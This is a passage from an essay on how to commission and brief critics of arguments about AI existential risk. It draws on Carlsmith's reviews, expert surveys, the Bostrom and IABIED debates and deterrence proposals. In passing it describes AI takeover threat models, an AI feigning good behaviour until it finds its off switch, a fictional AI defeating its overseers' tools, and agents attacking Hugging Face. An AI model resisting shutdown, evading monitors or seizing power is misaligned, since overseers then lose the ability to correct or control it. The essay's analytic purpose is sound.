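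Tarsney's point concerns the most philosophical of the premises, that losing power would be a catastrophe. Yet the three philosophers who estimated its probability gave 80%, 90% and 98%, while the superforecasters gave 40%. Carlsmith considered this largely an ethical question, so he was even less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, giving them a combined probability of 42% against his 21%. They thought the last three were far less likely, giving them a 0.5% chance if the first three held, against his 25%. The 2070 deadline may explain part of the gap on the last three. In a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if human-level AI arrives by 2070.

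Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. But he acknowledged that their skill may lie in how they weigh considerations everyone already knows, which is hard to put into writing. If he is right, superforecasters can tell a commissioner that an estimate looks too high even if they can't say which part of the argument is wrong.

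### Gaps in the panel

Hardly any reviewers argued against the incentives premise. In Carlsmith's summary of the main objections, the only one directly about it is the anonymous engineer's remark that demand for machine learning might slow. But Thorstad gave the premise a probability of 20%, and Neel Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave it 50%. A commissioner would want to follow up on these four reviewers' doubts. The unnamed economist was probably the reviewer best qualified to discuss incentives, but that review is not public.

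Some of the apparent agreement may come from the questionnaire, because reviewers had read Carlsmith's probabilities in the report before giving their own. Four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for the incentives premise. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "accept Joe's 40%" for alignment difficulty, and he also accepted the 65% for high-impact failures. A commissioner who wants independent estimates should remove the author's numbers from the reviewers' copy.

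The panel also had no specialist in how governments respond to disasters. This mattered because several reviewers relied on predictions about the response to warning shots, meaning accidents large enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Soares thought society would not learn much from them. COVID-19 did about ten trillion dollars of damage, he wrote, and he would bet against governments even banning the riskiest virus research afterwards. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. Regulators had suspended a vaccine over very rare side effects, and no country had sped up testing by deliberately infecting volunteers in 2020, so he expected governments to be more than cautious enough about AI. Carlsmith offered Soares the counterexample of strong public reactions to small nuclear accidents, and offered Aschenbrenner that of virus research. All three were arguing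 from anecdotes, and a historian of regulation might have known which cases were typical.

One reader was surprised that the list of reviewers included so few mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that getting their reactions had not been the priority. Open Philanthropy had chosen some reviewers because it expected them to disagree in one direction or the other, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some came through an open invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

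### Misreadings, and what was left of the objections

By Carlsmith's account, Aschenbrenner's review contained the clearest misreadings of the report. Aschenbrenner argued that competition would keep a misaligned AI in check, as it does with Amazon and China. He thought the case for doom needed either one system that leaps ahead of the rest, or many systems that deceive people in a correlated way for years. Carlsmith replied that his main concern required neither. He pointed out that humans constantly compete with each other, yet chimpanzees have still lost power to them. He also said the idea of someone in a garage suddenly building a system that leaps ahead of the rest felt like "a straw man".

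After they cleared this up, they still disagreed about what would happen if people couldn't build advanced systems they could trust. Aschenbrenner thought people could still hold their own with narrower AI, control of computing hardware and, if necessary, missiles aimed at data centres. Carlsmith thought such measures would be a temporary fix at best. This disagreement is a crux for the disempowerment premise, and a commissioner who had rejected the review because of its misreadings would have missed it.

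Aschenbrenner also seems to have discounted his total twice for the possibility that disempowerment would not be catastrophic. He counted mostly catastrophic cases when he gave disempowerment 20%, but then gave it only a 50% chance of being a catastrophe. Without the second discount, his total would be about 1%.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel used the word for a process in which a system improves its general way of behaving by running simulations. Carlsmith meant something closer to the everyday sense, working out what to do in a particular case by predicting the results. Garfinkel therefore denied that some kinds of neural network could plan at all, while Carlsmith thought they could. Several pages of the review depend on this difference, though the fire-exit example does not. The academic computer scientist's answer on the catastrophe premise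 was far below 0.1%, but Carlsmith notes in his summary that this reviewer may have misinterpreted the premise.

### Recruiting for each premise

These reviews suggest a procedure in which the commissioner lists the premises, notes which candidates already accept each one, and then finds at least one competent person who doesn't. The table applies this procedure to Carlsmith's argument after the fact. A reviewer counts as doubting a premise if they gave it at most half the probability Carlsmith did, a threshold that is arbitrary but easy to apply. The last column suggests how to fill the gaps.

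| Premise | Who doubted it | Who else to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Wallace | A machine-learning researcher who expects progress to stall |
| Incentives | Thorstad | An economist who expects firms to prefer narrower tools |
| Alignment difficulty | Garfinkel, Thorstad | An engineer who trains large models and finds bad behaviour easy to remove |
| High-impact failures | Thorstad, the anonymous engineer, the superforecasters | An accident investigator who expects small failures to prompt repairs |
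| Disempowerment | Aschenbrenner, Thorstad, the anonymous computer scientist, the superforecasters | A military or cybersecurity specialist who thinks states could shut such systems down |
| Catastrophe | The anonymous computer scientist, perhaps by mistake, and the superforecasters | A moral philosopher who thinks that rule by AI might be acceptable |

The best critic of a premise is probably someone who accepts most of the others. Thorstad appears in four of the six rows, but he can't replace four separate reviewers, because someone who doubts nearly every step may have one general doubt that lowers all their answers. The engineer's 10% for high-impact failures is easier to interpret, because the same person gave 80% to alignment difficulty and 90% to disempowerment and so wasn't dismissing the subject.

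The author's probability can also be too low. Soares and Kokotajlo both put disempowerment at 95%, more than twice Carlsmith's figure, and a panel recruited only from doubters would not have made their case. The commissioner needs at least one critic above the author's estimate and one below it for each of the premises that matter most.

It is hard to say how much better matching critics to premises would work than asking a dozen clever people, because Open Philanthropy did not assign reviewers at random or try a second method for comparison. Twelve people are also too few to show what any profession thinks, and the four philosophers' estimates ranged from 12% to 0.00002%. Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews and also employed Carlsmith, which could have discouraged harsh reviews, though Thorstad still wrote one.

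Recruiting reviewers by premise would also have missed the multi-stage fallacy, which is an objection to how Carlsmith put the premises together. At least one reviewer should therefore not be assigned a premise. That person could divide the argument differently and see whether the final estimate changes.

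## Preparing outsiders to attack the argument actually made

An outsider recruited to test one premise still has to understand the rest of the argument, if only to see what that premise is for. Few outsiders start with that background, even if they work on AI every day.

### How much AI experts know about the safety literature

Severin Field measured this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About a tenth replied. He also approached doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

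Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. Among them, 47% knew the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue human values) well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 21% for instrumental convergence. Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Thorstad's main objection to Carlsmith's report concerned instrumental convergence, an idea that 63% of Field's respondents had at most heard of.

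People who knew these ideas were less relaxed about AI. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers probably explain part of that gap, since they could have made up a third of the people who knew the term, and their average answer was 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some other links were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

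*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the main safety considerations. The survey can't show that, because although reading may have changed people's minds, people who were already worried may also have read more, and the same pattern would appear if sceptics had been filtered out of the audience. Field also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned excerpts, each taking under five minutes. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per excerpt, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

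Longer conversations may do more. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, in a series published by the AI safety organisation Arkose. According to *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Few of the people Gates contacted agreed to talk, so the group was probably friendlier than average. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment, and those figures would presumably be higher now.

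Gates put the main arguments to the researchers and wrote to them again five or six months later. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that, of the 82 who replied, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% had done something new in their work as a result. The follow-up did not ask which way their beliefs had moved. Among people who had accepted Gates's argument about alignment, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of those others may have accepted the argument later, or they may just have found the conversation interesting.

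### A disputed misreading

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI could quickly exceed human intelligence and take control of the future. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, was an outsider to Bostrom's premises but not to AI. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he praised the book's survey of the routes to such an AI but found serious flaws in the rest.

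Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He wrote that several of the claims Davis had attributed to Bostrom were stronger than Bostrom's own, and then argued with Davis about the premises themselves.

| Bostrom's claim | Davis's criticism | MIRI's reply | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself could become superintelligent quickly | This treats intelligence as a single quantity with almost no upper limit, and the fast pace depends on that | The single quantity is a simplification that the argument can do without | A doubt about a step, which Bostrom's presentation invited |
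| A superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over humanity | Bostrom assumes near-omnipotence, but an elephant's larger brain gives it no such power over mice | Bostrom never claims omnipotence, and thinking a million times faster would be enough | A rejected premise, in exaggerated terms |
| Giving an AI good goals is very hard | Bostrom thinks intelligence is fairly easy and ethics hard, yet an AI that understands morality could be told to follow it | Bostrom never calls intelligence easy, and an AI could understand morality without adopting it | A misreading, followed by a rejected premise |

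The first row is the hardest to judge. Bostrom wrote that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In one of his examples, the resulting curve reaches infinity after 18 months. He added that physical limits would intervene first and that the equations were only illustrations. Bensinger therefore objected that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite. But Davis had allowed for physical limits in a footnote, and had predicted that Bostrom would call treating intelligence as a single dimension a simplification. He was actually arguing that the case for a fast takeoff becomes much weaker without that simplification.

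Another reader of both works took up that point in *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*. This reader thought Bostrom clearly did not believe that intelligence was one-dimensional, but agreed that his chapter would have been stronger with several dimensions. Even with that change, the reader thought a fast takeoff would be likely unless the abilities needed for improving AI ran into a bottleneck. Davis and Bostrom could then disagree about a definite question, whether such a bottleneck is likely. The same reader found no significant misrepresentation in the review overall, so two people who knew the book well disagreed about how badly Davis had misread it.

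The disagreement about power was substantive, and a reply could not clear it up. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) still lists the relationship between intelligence and power among Davis's disagreements with Bostrom. According to AI Impacts' *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, he also gave a less than 1% chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within two hundred years.

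Informal comments from an insider had not prevented the overstatements. Davis thanks Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, for feedback on the review. It isn't clear whether Muehlhauser objected to the wording, but nobody had to approve a summary of Bostrom's argument before Davis criticised it.

### How a list of premises narrowed a dispute

A similar dispute followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objected that the book depends on a fast takeoff but hardly defends the idea. Collier also worries about superintelligent AI and is an outsider mainly to the premise of a fast takeoff.

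An earlier version of her review went further and called an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, essential to everything that followed in the book. Max Harms disputed this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He went through the eight main points listed in Peter Wildeford's review of the book and checked which depended on an explosion. He found that it wasn't needed for the first four, which are that superintelligence is possible, that its mind would be alien, that training can't reliably make it nice, and that it would seek power. Harms guessed that Collier was really objecting to the fifth point, that humanity gets only one chance to make such a system safe.

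Collier agreed that her wording had been inaccurate but kept a narrower objection. The book claims that everyone *will* die, whereas she would have accepted that the chance of this is unacceptably high. She thought certainty required a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, because if progress is gradual, people might learn enough from the weaker systems. Harms thinks practice on weaker systems helps but still leaves only one attempt at the first system able to take over the world. Collier doubts that there is such a clear threshold, because an AI could be far better than human experts and still fail to take over. They could have started from this disagreement if Collier had seen Wildeford's list before she wrote.

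Collier reported that Yudkowsky had told her his argument did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed. An author is the authority on what they meant but can be wrong about what their argument depends on. A critic who attacks an unstated assumption may therefore be right even when the author sincerely denies making it.

The book probably caused some of the trouble. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects when a defender of the book argues from a 10% chance of ruin, because he thinks the book claims much more. If careful readers can't agree on how strong a conclusion is, the authors should restate it.

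### Four steps before the critic writes

The commissioner should begin by writing a one-page statement of the argument, with numbered premises, the conclusion and references to where the original supports each point. It should also include how sure the author is of each premise, since much of Collier's objection concerned the difference between "might" and "will". The statement should use plain words rather than the field's own terms. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents thought that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. For Amodei's waiting period, a commissioner could start from the six premises in his case and ask him to correct them.

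The next item is a list of claims that the argument does not make. In Amodei's case, an entry on coordination with China might have prevented Lifland's misreading. The commissioner can compile the list by asking which familiar argument a newcomer is likely to confuse with this one. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives the example of people who test edge-detection algorithms for a living and mistake any warning about AI for naïve fear of a robot uprising.

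Gates's interviews are a useful guide to other likely objections. When researchers rejected the argument that an AI would resist being shut off, they most often said that developers would not design its objective that way, or that people would oversee it. Davis thought an off switch hidden inside the machine would be enough. The briefing should show where the author answers these objections without implying that the answers are right. One answer to Davis is that an AI could behave well until it had found the switch, or until people depended on the AI too much to turn it off.

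Authors could abuse this list by disowning any assumption they find hard to defend. The list should therefore record only what the author does not claim, and the critic should still be free to show that the argument needs a disowned assumption.

The third step is a restatement test. The critic summarises the argument in about 300 words, and the author approves the summary or marks its errors. The author must support each correction with a passage from the original. If there is none, the author adds the missing sentence to the argument, where every critic can see it. Two rounds should be enough. If the author still objects, an editor decides whether the summary is fair, and the commissioner should consider whether the argument is too vague to review.

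Davis would have failed this test on the claim that intelligence is more or less easy to achieve, but he could have corrected the mistake quickly, and his doubts about power would still have stood. A critic can pass the test without conceding anything. Opposed groups of forecasters have summarised each other's case on AI risk and continued to disagree.

Finally, the critic gets about a week to send the author written questions. The author may explain what a premise means or point to evidence, but should not comment on planned objections, since a confident answer might lead a critic to drop a good objection. Every critic should see all the questions and answers, and the commissioner should publish them with the reviews.

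### Sorting the objections

When the reviews come in, the commissioner has to decide what each objection calls for. Most will fall into one of four groups.

| Kind of objection | How to recognise it | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The argument neither makes the claim nor needs it | Davis on intelligence being easy to achieve | Ask the critic to repair or drop it |
| Rejected premise | The critic states the premise fairly and denies it | Davis on whether intelligence brings power | Look for evidence, or for a specialist in that premise |
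| Invalid step | The critic says the conclusion does not follow, even if the premises are true | Collier's view that past failures to control AI show that control might fail, not that it must | Ask the author for a further premise or a weaker conclusion |
| Factual error | A fact or figure is wrong | Field's abstract has 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but his own results imply at least 37% | Correct it and see whether the conclusion changes |

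One objection can belong to two groups. Davis's complaint about ethics is partly a misreading and partly a rejection of a premise, so the commissioner should separate the two parts before deciding anything.

Critics also make factual errors, but these may not undermine their objections. One commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* checked Collier's account of the book's takeover story and found several mistakes. For example, Collier had written that the AI in the story develops a non-verbal way of reasoning, when its developers had built that in from the start. A second commenter accepted the correction but pointed out that the AI later changes how it thinks in a way that defeats its overseers' tools. Collier could have made the same objection with the facts corrected. So a commissioner should sort the best repaired version of each objection, not the critic's first wording.

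The author should not sort the objections, because "misreading" is a convenient label for one that is hard to answer. Two people, one of whom doubts the conclusion, could sort the list separately and publish any differences. If several critics pass the restatement test and still make the same mistake, the fault is more likely to be in the author's text.

### Who should write the briefing

A briefing can persuade the critic as well as inform them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. Audience questions followed. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability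 that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

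(One person had no familiarity at all.)

The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The decline among experts comes from only two people and may be due to chance.

This is limited evidence about briefings. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already around 50%. There was no comparison group, and 40 people who answered the first survey did not answer the second, perhaps because some left unimpressed. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. If the arguments were good, the newcomers may have been right to change their estimates. But a commissioner pays an outsider for an independent judgement, and an hour with the author seems able to change that judgement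 even when a moderator raises objections.

An argument's authors are best placed to write an accurate briefing on it, but they also have the strongest reason to make it look good. They may do this without noticing, by giving three pages to the premise they find most interesting and a line to the one they take for granted. Collier made this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want but very little on how it would come about.

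A neutral editor is more likely to notice a gap like that. Finding one is difficult, since anyone who knows the subject well enough may already accept the argument. Editors can also make mistakes, so the author should check the briefing for accuracy, citing passages as in the restatement test. Wildeford's list suggests this can work. He was reviewing the book, not promoting it, and Harms still thought his summary good enough to use in the book's defence. For most commissioned reviews, an editor's briefing that the author has checked is probably better than one written by the author.

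Even a fair briefing influences what a critic pays attention to, so the critic should first read the original argument without help and write down every objection that comes to mind. The commissioner keeps this list private, because people may feel bound to defend an objection once others have seen it. After the briefing, the critic marks each objection as kept, changed or dropped, and gives a reason.

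If a critic drops an objection because "the author never says this", it was probably a misreading, but if the reason is "the author has thought about this more than I have", the objection should go back on the list. The first reading also shows the author how people will understand the argument without a briefing, which is how most legislators would read Amodei's essay.

Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares tested whether any of this produces better criticism, and a panel of half a dozen critics would be too small to find out. But the unaided reading takes only a few extra hours per critic, and it has to come before the briefing because critics can't do it afterwards.

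## Dissenting insiders, specialists from other fields, assigned critics and language models

Preparing a newcomer takes days of work, and the newcomer may still adopt the author's view. A commissioner can reduce both problems by recruiting people who already know part of the subject and have a reason to resist the conclusion. These include insiders who disagree with their colleagues and scholars of subjects the argument borrows from, such as war or economic growth. If nobody suitable is available, the commissioner can assign someone to argue the opposing side, or use a language model as the critic.

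### How much insiders disagree

Outsiders may think AI safety researchers agree more than they do. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional view that misaligned AI could take over, but McLean met more opposition to standard views than expected.

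| Topic | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble the language models of 2023? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
| Is takeover by misaligned AI a convincing story? | 7 yes, to some degree | 2 no |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
| Is regulation a good way to prevent disaster? | 7 emphasised it | 2 were unenthusiastic |
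| Should people campaign for a pause in AI development? | 1 yes | 3 no |

(Not every interview covered every topic, so the rows do not add up to 17.)

These counts can't show how common dissent is, because McLean picked people partly for diversity of opinion, which guaranteed some disagreement. But McLean also picked people who were easy to reach, so a commissioner who looks for dissenting insiders should be able to find some.

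Several dissenters objected to particular premises. Alex Turner argued that language models usually grasp what a user wants from a few words, whereas in the takeover story, systems misread every request. Turner thought that if AI did take over, it would be because a person had asked it to. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, which counts somewhat against this, although the attack was a long way from a takeover. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1%. She worried more about AI permanently concentrating wealth and power, which she put at around 5%.

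Belrose had also written against pausing AI development, and a reviewer can check whether her objections apply to Amodei's waiting period. She argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models and would make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely once it ended. The first objection has little force against Amodei's version, because safety staff could use the new model during the wait. The second depends on how much better the new model is than the one already in use. Gould and Bostock assumed a small gap, which would mean a small jump.

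Insiders who dissent on one premise still tend to share others. Everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so none of them was well placed to test whether the danger is real. Four interviewees thought people in the field did too little independent thinking, and one of the 17, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer to others without realising it. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of the MIRI staff McLean contacted was available to answer.

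### A rival's reply

Employees of a competing company may know a subject as well as the author does, and they have a motive to find faults. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common measure that AI companies could use when setting safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026).

A language model first learns by predicting text, which is called pretraining. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. Its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring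 AI behaviour.

That summary of the plan comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind his main objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability.

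| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well and barely changes the loss. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining could push companies to pretrain smaller models and then train them more heavily, and potentially less safely, afterwards.

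This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki's proposed limits would also use other measurements. The figures show that the limits would have to rely heavily on those measurements. Faisal writes that Kaplan thinks OpenAI's brake "would not work", but Kaplan supports sharing loss data and offers to collaborate. Kaplan wants limits to depend on three other things: how capable the finished model is, whether it can get past the systems that monitor its behaviour, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

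An outsider made the basic objection four days before Kaplan replied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". He added that companies are hard to compare because scores depend on each company's data and on how it splits text into pieces. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

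Kaplan could add numbers from inside a company, including scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. Outsiders can't easily check the scores because Anthropic calculated them with its own version of the index. Kaplan and Pachocki also seem to agree that companies may keep building stronger models as long as their safety work keeps up. A commissioner who wanted to test that premise would need a critic who doubts it.

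### What dissent can cost

Insiders may have good objections that they don't feel free to make. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had done. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for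 putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, nobody at the company knows what is allowed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

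The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a breach without revealing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Either way, employees elsewhere could become more cautious after seeing three people lose their jobs in a dispute over what they could share. A commissioner who approaches a company employee should therefore ask the employer to confirm in writing which subjects the review may cover. Former employees are an alternative, but some are also bound by contracts. People McLean interviewed complained that these contracts can restrict what researchers say about a company long after they leave, in some cases for life.

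Anonymity helps, and two of Carlsmith's reviewers used it. But readers can't judge what an anonymous critic stands to gain, and in a small field, colleagues may recognise the critic anyway.

### Specialists who can follow the conversation

Many AI strategy arguments use an idea from an older field, and specialists in that field may know that the idea has failed before. They can help only if they understand enough about AI to see how the argument uses the idea.

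The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this kind of understanding interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and in a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field. Nine researchers compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which of the two was the physicist, and two thought it was Collins.

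A commissioner could run a small version of this test by asking a candidate and an insider the same five or six questions about AI, then having a second insider try to tell their answers apart. Hardly any candidate will do as well as Collins, but most reviews don't require it. The drawback of his method is that a critic who learns a field through years of conversation may pick up its assumptions along with its vocabulary.

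*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes an argument that needs review by specialists of this kind. The paper argues that if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. Because every state can expect this, the threat should deter them all from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

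Three defence analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. Mutual assured destruction works because a state that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate, so nobody gains by attacking first. MAIM relies on the threat of attacking first, against a rival that is developing AI but has not attacked. A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid drove Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. If preventive attacks tend to have that effect, sabotage might push AI projects into hiding. An AI researcher reviewing the paper would probably not know this history.

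Another political scientist, Jason Ross Arnold, argued that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress more reliably than they can. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect observation, and that the alternatives look worse. Later disclosures partly support Arnold. According to Faisal, Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan's figures also show that models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. A government also has spies, but if it relied on public estimates, it could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

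Strategists can miss things too. A strategist who thinks of superintelligence as one more weapon may overlook the paper's other reason for sabotage, that a rival might lose control of its system and endanger everyone. On that view, a state could have reason to attack even if it trusted its rival's intentions.

Economists played a similar part in the debate over Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which published their reviews. The report concluded that AI could plausibly make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate, by 2100. Davidson argued that, for most of history, more people produced more ideas, which raised output and so fed more people. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI that can do people's work could restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI workers.

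Growth economists have a standard objection to this kind of argument. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had argued a few years earlier that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however fast the rest advances. Suppose AI takes over 90% of all work at no cost, but the economy still needs the other 10% in fixed proportion. If everyone moves into the remaining tasks, output can rise tenfold but no further.

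That is a serious limit, but growth at 30% a year takes almost nine years to multiply output by ten. So even if the objection is right, explosive growth could happen for a while, though it couldn't last. The disagreement then depends on what share of essential work AI will never do, and an economist has no special knowledge of that. Economic history may even be misleading, since every earlier wave of automation left plenty of work for people.

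Some specialists question an assumption that insiders hadn't noticed making. Gillian Hadfield, one of McLean's interviewees, argued that AI researchers misunderstand values because they don't consult the social sciences. Researchers often speak of "human values" as if there were a fixed list to give a machine. Hadfield thinks norms emerge from how people behave towards each other, and so keep changing. For example, signs telling people to wear masks stayed up long after most people had stopped obeying them, and everyone knew which rules were still in force. Anyone who treats alignment as the problem of loading the right values into a system would have to answer this objection.

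### Critics who argue a side they don't hold

A commissioner who can't find anyone who rejects a premise can ask someone to argue against it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason to prefer a critic who believes the objection. He thought people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", and not only from their own teachers, who present them together with refutations. Someone who only recites an objection may not know its most persuasive form, or what its supporters say when challenged. But Mill also thought that where an important truth has no opponents, people should invent some and supply them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

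In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with assigned devil's advocates. In one experiment, groups discussed a problem with a person who took a minority position, either sincerely or openly as a devil's advocate. Some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know either way. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than any of the three kinds of role-play, including the one where the advocate believed the position, which suggests that announcing the role weakens the effect. In a related study, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further reasons for the view they already held.

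These were short discussions among people with little at stake. A commissioned review is a written document that the author can study for weeks, so the bad effects of role-play may be smaller there. Assigned critics can also be better than none. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process.

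Kestin's conversation with Soares at Harvard resembled assigned criticism, since Kestin raised other people's objections. Newcomers still moved towards Soares's view. Soares may have had the better arguments, but a moderator working from a list is also at a disadvantage. When Soares answered an objection, someone who held it might have known a reply that Kestin didn't.

An assigned critic is therefore most useful where the panel has a gap, as Carlsmith's did on the incentives premise. If no economist had been willing to argue against that premise, Open Philanthropy could have asked someone to interview three or four executives who had chosen narrower tools and write up their best case. The critic would then be reporting reasons that people had acted on, and could take the author's answer back to them. The review should identify the critic as assigned, since readers might otherwise mistake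 the critique for evidence that an informed person rejects the premise.

### Language models as helpers

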